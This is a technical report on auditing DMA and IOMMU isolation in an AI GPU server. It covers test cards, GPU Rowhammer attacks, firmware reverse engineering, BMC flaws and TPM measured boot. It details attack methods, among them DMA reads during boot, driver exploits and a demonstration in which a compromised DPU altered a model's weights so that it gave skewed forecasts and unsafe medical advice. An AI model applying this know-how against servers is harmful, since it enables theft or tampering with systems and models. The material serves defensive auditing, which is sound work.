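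The boards in CERT's notice VU#382314 failed in the firmware phase, and a test card would have exposed the failure by reading memory that the firmware reported as protected. However, an FPGA-based card takes a moment to load its design. If it finishes loading after the vulnerable period, it records no forbidden access and the server appears to pass. Testers can avoid this by powering the card from outside the server before they switch the server on.

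The handover from firmware to Linux is worth testing separately, even on a board with correct firmware, because Linux normally resets AMD's IOMMU at that point. A card that sends requests continuously and timestamps the replies can show whether the reset leaves memory unprotected, and for how long.

A restart repeats the early boot phases, but memory may keep some of its old contents if the power stayed on. On an ordinary server, these could include model weights. The tester can write a pattern to memory before the restart and have the card search for it as soon as the PCIe link is up.

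For SEV-SNP, a refusal alone does not show which check blocked the request, because the IOMMU's page tables would normally block it before the RMP checked who owned the page. To test the RMP, the operator has to map the private page for the card in those tables, so that only the RMP can refuse the request.

### Requests between devices

A test of peer-to-peer traffic needs two cards. The first exposes a window of its own memory, as a GPU can, with a known pattern in it, and the second tries to read the pattern. If the PCIe switches send such requests up to the processor, the IOMMU should block the read. If a switch forwards the request directly to the first card, the read succeeds and the IOMMU logs nothing.

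This test needs two positive controls. The processor should be able to read the window, which shows the pattern is there. On a spare machine with the redirection turned off, the second card should also be able to read the window, which shows the cards can communicate.

Fourteen devices make 14 × 13 = 182 sender-target pairs, of which 56 are between GPUs. Moving cards to test every pair would take far too long. The route depends mainly on the ports between two slots, so a tester could choose one pair under the same switch, one under different switches and one attached to different processors, then compare the ACS settings on the remaining ports.

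The card should also send requests marked as already translated. Markettos and colleagues tried this on Linux. Their card could not reach any memory until it advertised ATS. Linux then enabled the feature, and the card had unrestricted access to memory even though the IOMMU was on. ACS can block such requests, but the relevant control was off by default. Of their test machines, only the server and a Dell laptop supported ATS.

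### How much memory a test covers

The example server's 2 TiB of memory divides into 2⁴¹ / 2¹² = 2²⁹ pages of 4 KiB, or about 537 million. If a fraction *f* of these pages is wrongly open and the card probes *n* pages at random, the probability that every probe misses the open pages is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When 1 GiB is wrongly open, *f* is 1/2,048, and 10,000 probes all miss it about 0.8% of the time. The same number of probes would find a single open page with a probability of 10,000 / 537 million, or about 0.002%.

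| Size of the hole | Open pages | Chance that 10,000 random probes find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 GiB | 262,144 | 99.2% |
| 10 MiB | 2,560 | 4.7% |
| 2 MiB | 512 | 0.95% |
| 4 KiB | 1 | 0.002% |

If all 10,000 probes fail, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that less than about 0.03% of the memory is open, which could still be roughly 0.6 GiB. The exceptions in the Linux kernel's sample Intel log were 12 KB and 10 MB, so random probing would probably miss mistakes of those sizes.

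These figures assume that each address the card sends maps to the same physical address. With translation on, a card that uses 48-bit addresses can target a 256 TiB range, 128 times the server's memory. Ten thousand random probes would then have less than a 4% chance of finding a 1 GiB window. Markettos and colleagues had an easier search because most operating systems gave out low addresses, so scanning the first few gigabytes was enough.

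A fast card could try every page instead. At an assumed 100,000 reads per second, a sweep of 2 TiB would take about 90 minutes. This is feasible on a spare machine, but drivers would change the tables during the sweep, and hundreds of millions of blocked reads could overflow the fault log. A sweep is also far too slow to test a boot phase that lasts seconds.

If the number of probes is limited, they are better used at the boundaries of memory regions, because plausible mistakes include a wrong start address, a wrong length, and a large page that covers more than its intended region. Probing both sides of a region's two edges takes four probes, so fifty regions need only 200. Useful regions to test include the firmware's exceptions, the system management memory, the RMP and the card's own buffers.

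Boundary probes can find mistakes only around regions the tester knows about, so the test also needs a walk of the IOMMU's page tables. The walk covers every page in the tables, and the probes test whether the hardware enforces the tables on a few hundred of those pages. If a probe succeeds where the tables show no mapping, the tester has found either an outdated cached translation or a path around the IOMMU.

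### Systems that exposed data with the IOMMU on

A device can do harm without making any forbidden memory requests. Markettos and colleagues demonstrated this on operating systems that are now mostly out of use. Among the systems they surveyed, only macOS turned the IOMMU on by default, so they enabled it themselves on Linux and FreeBSD. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.1 also left it off by default, despite having a formal security certification.

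| System tested | What the card reached with the IOMMU on |
| --- | --- |
| macOS 10.10–10.13 | Network buffers belonging to every device, including decrypted VPN traffic |
| FreeBSD and its desktop variant TrueOS | Nothing at first; as a working network card, kernel pointers that it could overwrite |
| Linux (Ubuntu 16.04, Fedora 25, Red Hat 7.1) | Unrelated kernel data that shared pages with packet buffers |
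| Windows 10 Enterprise, with its optional virtualization-based security | Almost all memory except a protected container |

Windows 7, 8.1 and the Home and Pro editions of Windows 10 did not use the IOMMU, so the card could read and change all of their memory.

The FreeBSD result matters most for test design. A simple card that only sent requests found no open pages, so the machine would have passed a test that used only such a card. When the card behaved like a network card, the driver attached and opened pages for it. Those pages also held pointers that the kernel later followed. Using only accesses that the IOMMU permitted, the card could change one of these pointers and redirect the kernel to code of the attacker's choice.

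On Linux, the IOMMU opens memory in whole pages of at least 4 KB, but the network driver used 2 KB buffers, so the other half of an open page could belong to any part of the kernel. The card could prolong this exposure by not confirming that it had finished with a packet. Linux then kept the page open while other software reused the rest of it. The team saw plaintext VPN traffic in such pages.

Stricter use of the IOMMU is slower because the system has to open and close memory pages for each packet, and a 40-gigabit network card can transfer up to 60 million packets a second. Markettos and colleagues thought this might explain why Linux and FreeBSD left the IOMMU off by default.

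In macOS 10.12.4, Apple blocked the attack that took over the kernel through these pointers. Microsoft added Kernel DMA Protection in 2018, but only for Thunderbolt devices, and only on computers that shipped with Windows 10 version 1803 or older ones whose manufacturers issued a firmware update. Intel also released updates. The team described the vendors' fixes as partial.

Linux has changed a great deal since then, so the 2019 results do not show what a current kernel exposes. Its DMA-FQ mode still has one of the trade-offs, so a current test should include reads just after the driver has released a buffer. The test card should also be able to imitate a real device.

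### Attacks that start inside the GPU

Recent Rowhammer attacks on GPUs amount to access tests by a device that the server's owner installed on purpose. Rowhammer is a weakness of memory chips in which very frequent access to some rows of cells flips bits in neighbouring rows. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first such flips on a separate graphics card, eight in total across four memory banks of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, and used them to reduce the accuracy of machine-learning models.

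Three studies presented in May 2026 went further by flipping bits in the GPU's page tables, which are stored in GPU memory. This let an ordinary GPU program control its own address translations and read or write all GPU memory. The program could also direct the GPU to addresses in the host's memory, which left the IOMMU as the main barrier between the program and the host.

In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues examined 25 cards from two NVIDIA generations and found that nearly all the RTX A6000 cards were vulnerable. Their method produced an average of 129 bit flips per memory bank. They ran the full attack on an A6000 in a machine with a 64-core AMD EPYC 7763 server processor. Over 100 trials, the attack took an average of 63 seconds to flip a bit and reach any chosen part of the host's memory. In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues obtained a similar result from a desktop card, the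 RTX 3060. A press account quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* put their count at 1,171 flips on that card and 202 on a second model, which Tom's Hardware identified as the A6000.

| Study | Card used for the attack | IOMMU | Access to the host |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *GDDRHammer* | RTX A6000, GDDR6 | Off, according to press reports | All memory |
| *GeForge* | RTX 3060, GDDR6 | Off | Any chosen memory |
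| *GPUBreach* | RTX A6000, GDDR6 | On | Driver buffers, then root through driver flaws |

Wan and colleagues state the IOMMU condition directly, labelling their access to host memory "Without IOMMU". Tom's Hardware garbled this, writing that the attack works "even when" the IOMMU is disabled. The evidence for *GDDRHammer* is less direct. The account Schneier quoted contrasts both attacks with *GPUBreach*, which works with the IOMMU on, but The Hacker News gives the condition only for *GeForge*. Still, access to all of the host's memory is what one would expect without IOMMU translation, and Hu and colleagues list stricter IOMMU isolation as a possible defence.

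Pass-through mode probably does not stop either attack when the GPU stays assigned to the host, so that mode or an IOMMU disabled in the firmware menu could explain the EPYC result. An operator who reads that these attacks need the IOMMU "off" should therefore check that it is translating addresses, not just that it is enabled.

The press account also described the IOMMU as disabled by default in firmware menus. It is unclear whether this is true of servers. The one server board that Markettos and colleagues tested, for an old Xeon E5, did not enable it by default. AMD's and Lenovo's setup guides for newer servers do not establish which setting the machines ship with. The default on the Dell example is also unclear, but if SEV-SNP is running there, Linux must have found the IOMMU enabled.

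*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack from a compromised GPU that obtained root, the highest privilege on the host, with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU confined the GPU to the buffers that NVIDIA's driver shares with it. But the driver did not adequately check the data in those buffers, because normally only privileged parts of the GPU write to them. The compromised GPU wrote false values there, which caused the driver to overwrite other kernel memory. By reading the driver's code, the researchers found dozens of places where it used data from the GPU without adequate checks.

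An access test would have passed on this machine, as it would have on FreeBSD with the simple card. The IOMMU worked correctly, and the flaw was in the driver. Finding such a flaw requires reading the driver or feeding it malformed data from an emulated device. The team also extracted a language model's weights from GPU memory. The IOMMU plays no part in that attack because the attacking program was already running on the same GPU.

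### Other kinds of GPU memory

All the successful attacks above targeted GDDR6, the memory in many workstation cards and some cloud servers. *GPUBreach* also worked only if error-correcting code (ECC), which detects and repairs flipped bits, was off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default on GDDR6 cards, and they estimated that it uses about 6% of the memory and reduces speed by up to 10%. NVIDIA told Hu and colleagues that owners should turn ECC on. Doing so may not be enough, because *GPUThor* (2026) presents Rowhammer attacks on GDDR6 cards with ECC, and its threat model assumes the IOMMU is also on.

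Data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked chips next to the processor. Neither the flip counts from GDDR6 nor the access patterns that caused them apply to HBM. The GPUHammer project saw no flips on an A100. *GPU Memory Exploits*, by the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams, says that error correction inside the memory chips of the A100 and H100 probably hides single flips, but that several flips at once might get past it. Hu and colleagues also cite earlier research that produced Rowhammer flips in HBM2, so the lack of a published attack on these GPUs does not prove that they are immune.

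The example server falls into neither group, because its RTX PRO 6000 cards use GDDR7. Tom's Hardware reported that the researchers had not compromised cards with this memory. GDDR7 chips have built-in error correction, which Lin and colleagues expect to reduce the threat but not remove it. They also note that NVIDIA's security notice lists Blackwell among the generations that Rowhammer may affect.

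The driver flaws are more likely than the bit flips to carry over to server cards. Lin and colleagues found the flaws in driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05 and described the attack on the host as independent of the GPU model. When they simulated the bit flip on an L4, a server card, the rest of the attack worked. An attacker who gained control of an HBM card without bit flips might therefore be able to attack the host through the same flaws. Lin and colleagues list the effect of GPU confidential computing on their attack as unknown.

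## Reverse engineering of closed firmware

An access test can show that memory was open during boot, but not why. The firmware's machine code contains every instruction that sets up the IOMMU, along with the conditions under which those instructions run. Reverse engineering recovers both from the binary, without the source code.

Schlüter and colleagues described this work in detail for a current AMD server. Before carrying out the Fabricked attack, they analysed the boot firmware of an ASRock server board with an EPYC 9135, a processor of the same generation as the example server's. They wanted to know which code sets the routes that memory requests take inside the processor package, and what stops later software from changing those routes. An auditor could study the IOMMU's setup in the same way.

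### From an image to readable code

The analyst first needs a copy of the firmware. A download from the vendor is easy to get but contains factory defaults rather than the settings saved on a particular server. The analyst can instead read the flash chip on the board with an external reader while the server is off. That copy includes the saved settings and any modifications, and the operator's software cannot alter it during the read.

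The image contains many programs. UEFITool splits the boot firmware into modules, and PSPTool extracts the PSP's firmware, which AMD stores in a non-standard format. The boot modules run in stages, with early ones preparing basic functions such as main memory and later ones starting devices such as drives and the BMC. Many modules have readable names, so Schlüter and colleagues could begin with those whose names suggested that AMD had supplied them.

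A disassembler then turns the machine code into readable instructions, and a decompiler turns those into approximate C code. The team used IDA Pro, a commercial tool. Ghidra is a free alternative, and the coreboot project, which writes open boot firmware, has contributed UEFI module support to it. The IDA Pro add-on efiXplorer can analyse a whole image and infer which modules depend on which. The output still lacks most of the names and comments that the programmers wrote, so the analyst faces thousands of functions labelled only by their addresses.

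### Finding the code that configures isolation

Debug messages, which developers often leave in the shipped binary, help the analyst find the relevant functions. So does published code that does the same job, which exists for some closed firmware. openSIL is the published code for AMD's initialization, and coreboot covers some of the board maker's part. Intel's *Using IOMMU for DMA Protection in UEFI* describes EDK II, an open-source implementation of the general UEFI framework, and gives advice on blocking DMA attacks.

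Schlüter and colleagues found a function in openSIL that reads the routing registers after checking that its inputs fall within fixed limits. They found a function in ASRock's binary with closely matching checks, the same branches and equivalent arithmetic, and concluded with some confidence that the two did the same thing. They made a signature from the ASRock function, a pattern that IDA Pro could search for in other modules.

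The signature did not match in the later boot stage, apparently because the compiler had dropped a branch that this stage never used. The team made a second signature from the shorter code. An auditor who relied on only the first signature could have concluded that no later module changed the registers.

The researchers used several sources to find out what locks the registers. A comment in openSIL attributes the lock to the PSP, and coreboot's code documents some of the requests that boot firmware can send to the PSP. In ASRock's image, the researchers found a module with eleven kinds of request, ten of which had debug names. One name referred to locking the routing registers. The paper's text and table give different numbers for this request, a small error that shows why findings copied from a binary need a second check.

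### Checking the reading on hardware

Conclusions drawn from decompiled code still have to be tested on the machine. Schlüter and colleagues tested theirs by adding a small module to the firmware that showed results on the board's two-digit diagnostic display. The module could change a routing register during boot. When they tried to change one from Linux, the write instruction completed without an error, but the register kept its old value. A tester therefore has to read a register back to know whether a write worked. Firmware modified to skip the lock left the registers writable, which confirmed the meaning of the debug message.

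These experiments need a board that accepts modified firmware. Many manufacturers allow only images they have signed, and some boards enforce this with a separate chip. The ASRock board had no such restriction. The researchers did not try rented cloud servers, because providers restrict firmware changes and a bad image could disable the machine. They also lacked a board for the two previous processor generations, so their hardware results cover one board and one generation.

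Even if a server accepts only signed firmware images, an analyst can predict register values from the firmware code and compare them with the values on the running machine. The analyst can also check the prediction from outside with an access test.

### Isolation questions that the code can answer

The code is especially useful for questions about early boot, which the operating system cannot observe. To find out whether the IOMMU is on before devices can use DMA, the analyst locates the code that enables each and checks which runs first. Within a UEFI boot stage, modules can run in any order that satisfies their declared dependencies. If the module that lets devices use DMA declares a dependency on the one that sets up the IOMMU, the IOMMU should be on first at every boot. Without that dependency, the order may happen to be right in one firmware version and wrong in another.

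This kind of analysis could in principle have found the fault in VU#382314, the notice about firmware that reported DMA protection without initializing the IOMMU. The analyst would have followed the code that reports the protection and checked whether the same path also enables the hardware. If, as AMI said, the fault was not in its shared code, the analyst would have had to examine each maker's image separately. Even after the discovery, coordination took about four months, from 14 August 2025, when the CERT Coordination Center notified the four affected makers, to publication on 17 December.

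The image also shows what a menu option does. UEFI firmware stores its setup menus in a standard form that tools can convert to text. The security company MDSec published this text for an Intel machine, and it includes an option called "Control Iommu Pre-boot Behavior". According to its help text, the option enables the IOMMU before boot if the firmware has also installed two descriptions of the hardware. An administrator could therefore select the option and get no protection because one of the descriptions was missing. The text also shows where the firmware saves the choice, so the analyst can look for code that reads it and, if there is none, conclude that the option has no effect.

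| Question | Evidence in the image | What only the machine can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the IOMMU on before devices can use DMA? | The order that module dependencies guarantee | Whether the hardware blocks requests |
| Can later software change the settings? | A lock on every path out of the firmware | Whether a changed value persists |
| Which menu option controls DMA protection? | The menu definition and the code that reads the choice | The choice saved on this server |
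| Which memory exceptions do devices get? | The code that builds the ACPI tables | The actual addresses, which can depend on installed hardware |

### Where reading the code stops

The last column of the table is long because much of the configuration is decided at run time. The code may enable the IOMMU or leave it off, depending on a saved setting, an installed card or an instruction from the BMC. An analyst who has only the vendor's download can describe both code paths but cannot tell which one a particular server takes.

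Hardware can also behave differently from how the code describes it. AMD has published source code for the PSP's SEV-SNP firmware. Schlüter and colleagues read version 1.55:25, but their test machine ran the newer 1.55:44. The published code lacked the file that defined an important flag, which they found in another AMD repository. According to that file, the PSP was requesting ordinary main memory, but their experiments showed that the processor's internal routing could still send the request elsewhere. They could not determine whether this was a hardware bug, intended behaviour with misleading comments, or a flag lost in transit, and reading more firmware would probably not have settled the question.

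Intel's platform checks are even harder to study. TDX uses modules signed by Intel and code similar to microcode to check how the boot firmware has configured the machine. According to Schlüter and colleagues, Project Zero, Google's security research team, considered the threat of malicious boot firmware when it reviewed TDX and found no weakness. It also said that the lack of specifications and source code was a problem for the evaluation. Fewer Intel faults in this area are publicly known, but this is weak evidence that Intel's checks are better, because outsiders can read more of AMD's platform.

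### Findings in BMC firmware

Encryption is another obstacle, though a survey of BMC firmware suggests it stops analysts less often than one might expect. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, Moore described collecting 282 firmware versions for BMCs and similar management devices from 40 vendors. He unpacked 168 of them into a complete file system using standard tools and no secret keys. Those 168 included at least one version from each of 33 vendors.

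The other images fell into three groups:

- Simple devices, such as power controllers, ran one small program and had no file system to extract.
- HPE's iLO controllers used a single large signed program that Moore could still read.
- Huawei's older BMC images were encrypted with a key held in a security chip, and he found no way to open them without the device.

Analysis tools can give wrong results even when the image is readable. When Moore loaded an HPE image in the normal way, the tool reported about 672 functions that did not exist and found no links between code and text messages. He had to rebuild the memory layout from another table in the file. Of 24 analysis runs, 14 ran out of memory but still reported success. An auditor should therefore check how much of the image the tool covered before concluding that a protection is missing.

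The project ran from 1 July to 2 August. Moore reported 123 confirmed findings, 23 of them rated critical or high, and drafted 35 advisories for eight vendors. He tested five physical boards from two vendors and ran some of the other firmware in emulators. The published slides leave out the session on the flaws while vendors catch up on disclosure, so outsiders cannot yet check most of the findings. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* described the vulnerabilities as largely unpatched.

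Moore's highlighted results include two products relevant to the example server, Dell's iDRAC 10 and NVIDIA's BlueField-3. The owner would have to check which iDRAC generation and firmware version the machine has.

Moore's results on the link between the BMC and the host matter most for memory isolation. Earlier researchers had shown that HPE's iLO4 BMC can read and write host memory. Moore described the equivalent attack on ASPEED's widely used BMC chips as work in progress, and found that the host's IOMMU still restricted the chips' requests. But a compromised BMC could change the host's boot firmware or its settings so that the server started without the IOMMU. The IOMMU's protection therefore depends partly on a device it is supposed to restrict, so an audit of the IOMMU has to include the BMC's firmware and the settings the BMC can change.

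Large buyers can analyse closed firmware without the vendor's source code. NVIDIA's offensive security team found 18 vulnerabilities in a BMC firmware package used in data-centre servers, working only from a device image. Moore's history of the field dates the work to 2023.

### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

In October 2026, the firmware security company Eclypsium showed what an attacker might do after compromising a BMC or a data processing unit (DPU) such as the BlueField-3. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the demonstration as a partnership with NVIDIA. A CNN report, which Scripps News carried as *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, said that the attacker used the DPU to read and change code and data in the server's memory. The attack took less than a minute. The researchers altered a model's weights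 so that it gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another scenario, a model advised a user with chest pain to stay at home.

The attacker needed network access to the DPU or BMC, and certain security settings had to be off. The CNN report does not name those settings. An NVIDIA spokesperson said the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory access protections could block the attack. Eclypsium replied that how well the protections work depends on how customers configure and use them.

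Eclypsium sells firmware monitoring products, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Two outside hardware experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible, and one of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other DMA attacks. This similarity is the best reason to believe the result, because a DPU with unrestricted DMA can change weights held in ordinary memory, whoever performs the demonstration. The demonstration doesn't show how many AI servers run with the necessary settings off. On the example server, an operator should check that the IOMMU confines the BlueField-3 to its own buffers.

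### Showing that the analysed image is the one that runs

An analysis of one firmware image is useful only if the server runs that image. Auditors often find this harder to establish than what the code does. They have to show that the file the analyst studied matches the contents of the flash chip, and then that the server ran that code during a particular boot.

SEV-SNP still activated when Schlüter and colleagues booted their modified boot firmware image, so the kernel message that SEV-SNP is enabled doesn't show which boot firmware is installed.

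A vendor's signature check can accept a modified image if the check is faulty. PurePC's *Hakerzy mogą zainfekować płyty główne serwerów Supermicro nieusuwalnymi wirusami*, a Polish news report, described two flaws of this kind that the firmware security company Binarly disclosed in Supermicro BMCs in 2025. Some of the checks used a list inside the image to decide which regions to verify, so an attacker could add malicious content without invalidating the signature. One flaw let attackers bypass a fix that Supermicro had released that January. Supermicro issued new fixes for both flaws, but Binarly warned that these might not stop every variant. In January 2026, Binarly announced two more Supermicro flaws that let attackers install malicious BMC images.

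Signatures may also not cover saved settings. The Black Hat conference slides *Safeguarding UEFI Ecosystem* (2021) report that Intel Boot Guard, which verifies early boot code, does not protect the flash region that holds these settings. Two servers can therefore run identical, correctly signed code while only one has DMA protection on.

The auditor can compare the code regions read from the chip with the vendor's download and examine the settings separately. Some companies automate part of this. Eclypsium's *AI Infrastructure Assurance for Mission Critical Systems* (2026) advertises a database of 15 million known-good firmware images. An image that matches one in the database could still contain a mistake in the IOMMU setup. The operator could also replace the chip's contents after the auditor has read them, so the auditor needs a trustworthy hash recorded during a particular boot to link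 an image to that boot.

Each update requires new analysis. The analyst can compare the old and new images and concentrate on the modules that changed, but a new compiler version can alter many functions whose behaviour stayed the same, and Schlüter and colleagues' failed signature shows that a small change can prevent a match. On the example server, the boot firmware, BMC, GPUs and BlueField-3 all receive their own updates, so a report on last year's versions may be of little use in assessing the current machine.

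### Language models as readers of binaries

Language models could reduce the cost of repeating this work. Moore's project used 38 billion tokens, the units of text that models process, in about a month. Unpacking and analysis used only 5% of the tokens, while measuring how widely the flaws occurred used half.

Moore also gave the same decompiled module from HPE's iLO4 to eight language models, including versions of Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen. He tracked twelve entries, most of which covered a single weakness, and checked each one line by line against the code.

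| Models that reported the entry | Number of entries |
| --- | --- |
| All 8 | 6 |
| 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |

The models made 72 of the 96 possible reports, or 75%. Moore recommends running several models on the same file and counting how many agree, which helps remove false leads. But keeping only the entries that at least five models reported would have dropped three of the twelve, including two that only a single model had found.

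These results probably overstate how well the models would do in an isolation audit. A list of known entries cannot include flaws that nobody noticed, and Moore gives no count of false reports for each model. His scoring does have a separate category for a model that claims the code contains a check when it doesn't. That is the worst kind of error here, because an auditor might accept a protection that does not exist. The module also dealt with remote logins, whereas a model checking that the IOMMU starts before the devices do would have to follow dependencies across many modules and know how the hardware behaves.

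The wider project also needed a lot of checking. Moore kept 396 write-ups of failed experiments alongside the 123 confirmed findings. His code review found no known vulnerabilities in third-party components bundled with the firmware, whereas an outside tool produced nine candidates, seven of them for known vulnerabilities in such components. For now, a model's report is best treated as a lead that a person has to confirm in the code and, where possible, on hardware.

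### What the law permits

Firmware licences often prohibit reverse engineering, and the prohibition may still apply to someone who owns the server. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act separately restricts breaking technical protections such as encryption. An exemption that the Library of Congress reviews every three years allows good-faith security researchers to break these protections on a lawfully acquired device or with the authorization of the system's owner or operator. The exemption does not override a licence contract or other laws.

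European Union law lets a program's lawful user observe, study and test how it works, and permits decompilation under narrower conditions, mainly to make other software work with it. In *Top System* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a lawful purchaser may also decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation. An operator who suspects that the firmware fails to start the IOMMU has a reasonable argument for decompiling it under that ruling. The argument is weaker for an outside auditor who did not buy the firmware and is searching for faults in general. That auditor would do better to get written permission from both the operator and the firmware's vendor, on terms that let the auditor share the findings with the people relying on the audit.

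## Measured boot and processor attestation

Measured boot links a firmware image to a particular boot of the server. As the machine boots, each program records a hash of the next one before running it. The hashes accumulate in the trusted platform module (TPM), a chip or firmware component that can sign them for a remote verifier. With confidential VMs, the processor also signs a description of the VM it is protecting. Both kinds of evidence are most useful to an outside auditor, who cannot rely on the server's own logs.

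### How a TPM register records the boot

A TPM keeps the hashes in numbered registers. Software cannot write a chosen value to one of the boot registers. It can only extend the register, which combines the old value with a new hash:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(event))

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, ‖ joins two strings end to end, and the event is the code or setting that the firmware is measuring. *TPM-Attest* (Gedela and Yaswanth, 2026) uses the same formula in a system for detecting cheats in computer games. The boot registers return to their starting values only when the TPM resets, which should happen only when the whole machine resets.

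A toy example, small enough to check by hand, shows the effect of one setting. Each event's hash is a small number. Extending the register multiplies its old value by 10, adds the event's hash, squares the result and keeps the remainder after division by 997.

| Event | Event's hash | Register, DMA protection on | Register, DMA protection off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | none | 0 | 0 |
| Firmware code | 23 | 529 | 529 |
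| DMA protection setting | 41 if on, 42 if off | 76 | 769 |
| End marker | 17 | 544 | 577 |

With protection on, the second step gives 10 × 529 + 41 = 5,331, and 5,331² leaves a remainder of 76. The final values differ even though the last event is identical on both machines. Order also matters, because the register would end at 324 instead of 544 if the firmware measured the setting before the code.

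Anyone could find an event that changes the toy register from 577 back to 544. A SHA-256 register has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find an event that returns it to an earlier value.

### Replaying the event log

The final value alone doesn't show which events produced it, so the verifier also needs the event log, which the firmware keeps in ordinary memory. According to Microsoft's *TPM Replay*, the log contains every measurement the firmware made, plus some informational entries that do not extend a register. The verifier then works as follows.

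1. It sends the server a fresh random number. The TPM signs this number together with the register values, which produces a "quote". An old quote would contain the wrong number.
2. It checks the signature and the certificate that ties the signing key to a genuine TPM.
3. Starting from zero, it extends an imaginary register with each logged hash in order.
4. It compares the result with the signed value.
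5. It compares the individual hashes with reference values, the hashes it expects.

Suppose the operator starts the toy server with DMA protection off and then changes 42 to 41 in the log. Replaying the changed log gives 544, but the quote contains 577, so the verifier rejects the log.

Each log entry has a hash and a description, but only the hash goes into the register, so replaying the log doesn't detect a changed description. The operator could keep the hash 42 and change its description to "protection on". To catch this, the verifier has to recompute the hash from the description, where the format allows it, or learn from the vendor which hash stands for which setting.

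A replay can also fail on an uncompromised machine. A TPM may keep several banks of registers, one for each hash algorithm, and Intel warns that the verifier must use the bank that matches the log. Dasharo, an open-source firmware distribution, points out that boot loaders also extend registers, so a failed replay may not mean a firmware fault.

### Registers 0, 1 and 7

The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, defines the register layout in its *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023). The specification assigns registers 0 to 7 mainly to the stages before the operating system and 8 to 15 to the operating system. It is written for PCs, but servers generally use the same layout. The specification's page still lists the December 2023 version as the latest.

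| Register | Contents | Use in checking isolation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The board firmware's code and version | Identifies the UEFI that set up the IOMMU |
| 1 | Host configuration | May include menu settings |
| 7 | Secure Boot keys and policy, and security features that the firmware turned off | May show that DMA protection was off |

Secure Boot is the UEFI feature that lets only signed boot loaders run. *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, from TianoCore, the project that maintains the open-source UEFI framework, gives the rule that settings affecting boot security belong in register 7 and other settings belong in register 1.

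ZEDEDA's *Host Platform Configuration PCR 1 Interpretation Guide* warns that some manufacturers do not record all the listed events in register 1. The register's value also changes whenever the configuration does, and the cause can be hard to find without the logs from before and after. Administrators therefore have a good reason to leave register 1 out of their checks. But if a board's maker treats the IOMMU menu choice as ordinary configuration, they would be leaving out the only register that might reflect that choice.

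### When firmware has to log disabled DMA protection

Turning off DMA protection counts as disabling a security feature, so according to TianoCore the firmware must measure it into register 7. A normal boot with protection on adds no entry under this rule, although the Trusted Computing Group's profile aims more broadly for the chain to cover the code that ran and any security-relevant configuration data that may have influenced the platform.

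| Menu choice | IOMMU during boot | Entry in register 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off | Off | Yes, if the firmware follows the rule |
| On | Working | No |
| On | Never properly initialized, though the firmware reports protection as active | Probably no |

The last row covers the fault in CERT's notice VU#382314. Firmware would log the event if it read a menu setting of "off" or detected that initialization had failed. Judging from the notice, the firmware on the affected boards did neither, because it reported the protection as active. Register 7 would then hold the same value as on a working board with the same Secure Boot settings. This is an inference from the rule, and someone with an affected board could test it by reading the event log.

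A better rule would require the firmware to read the IOMMU's status register at every boot and log the value. An honest mistake like this one would then show up as a mismatch between the menu setting and the log. Malicious firmware could still log a false value.

### The code that measures first

Nothing earlier in the boot chain measures the code that makes the first measurement. The Trusted Computing Group describes this code as implicitly trusted and requires that nobody can change it except by means the manufacturer controls. An operator who can replace it can install code that records the hashes of the vendor's original image but runs something else. Schlüter and colleagues' ASRock board accepted modified boot firmware, so a TPM quote from that board might be of little use to an auditor. A quote is better evidence when the processor checks a signature on the first code before running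 it.

The profile also requires the TPM and the processor to restart together. An operator with physical access might be able to reset a separate TPM chip on its own and fill it with the measurements of a clean boot. The profile's only requirement for management controllers is that they must not prevent the machine from measuring and reporting its true state. A manufacturer can promise that a BMC meets this requirement, but the verifier cannot check it from the quote.

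Some machines let the operator switch measurement off in the firmware menu. If the operator does so, the profile requires the firmware to disable the TPM too, so the auditor gets no quote rather than a misleading one.

### Reference values, and what a match means

A register value is useful only if the verifier knows what value to expect. According to TianoCore's *Overview*, the firmware profile covers what the machine records as it boots, and a separate specification covers the reference values that the manufacturer asserts. The Trusted Computing Group's draft *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Integrity Measurement Specification* (2020) combines the two to meet guidance from NIST, the US standards agency.

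If a manufacturer publishes no reference values, the operator can try to calculate them from the downloaded image or record them from a machine that seems clean. Gedela and Yaswanth recorded them, storing the value of each machine's register 7 when it enrolled. A recorded baseline reveals later changes but not firmware that was already faulty when the baseline was recorded, because the faulty firmware's hash becomes the reference.

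Even with a perfect reference value, a matching hash shows only which closed firmware ran, not what that firmware does. The boards in VU#382314 had the fault in their makers' own firmware, so a verifier using official hashes would have accepted them. Someone has to discover such a fault through access tests or by reading the code, and after the fix, the verifier has to remove the faulty images' hashes from its list.

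The registers also record only the state at load time. Gedela and Yaswanth tested six attacks on their own system, running on a desktop PC. The system blocked a swapped program, an edited log, a replayed report and an emulated TPM, but it missed both attacks that changed the memory of a running program. Likewise, if an administrator switches a network card to IOMMU pass-through after boot, registers 0 to 7 do not change.

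### Late launch

Late launch starts a new chain of measurements after the closed boot firmware has finished. Intel's version is part of its Trusted Execution Technology (TXT), and AMD's uses a processor instruction called SKINIT. The Trusted Computing Group treats the new chain as independent of the one that starts at power-on, except that both use the same TPM.

On an Intel machine, software that is already running triggers the launch. The processor stops the other cores, loads a module signed by Intel, checks its signature and records its hash. This module inspects parts of the chipset's configuration, blocks DMA to the memory of the software about to start, and measures that software. AMD's launch has fewer steps. The processor blocks device access to a small loader, has the TPM hash it, and runs it.

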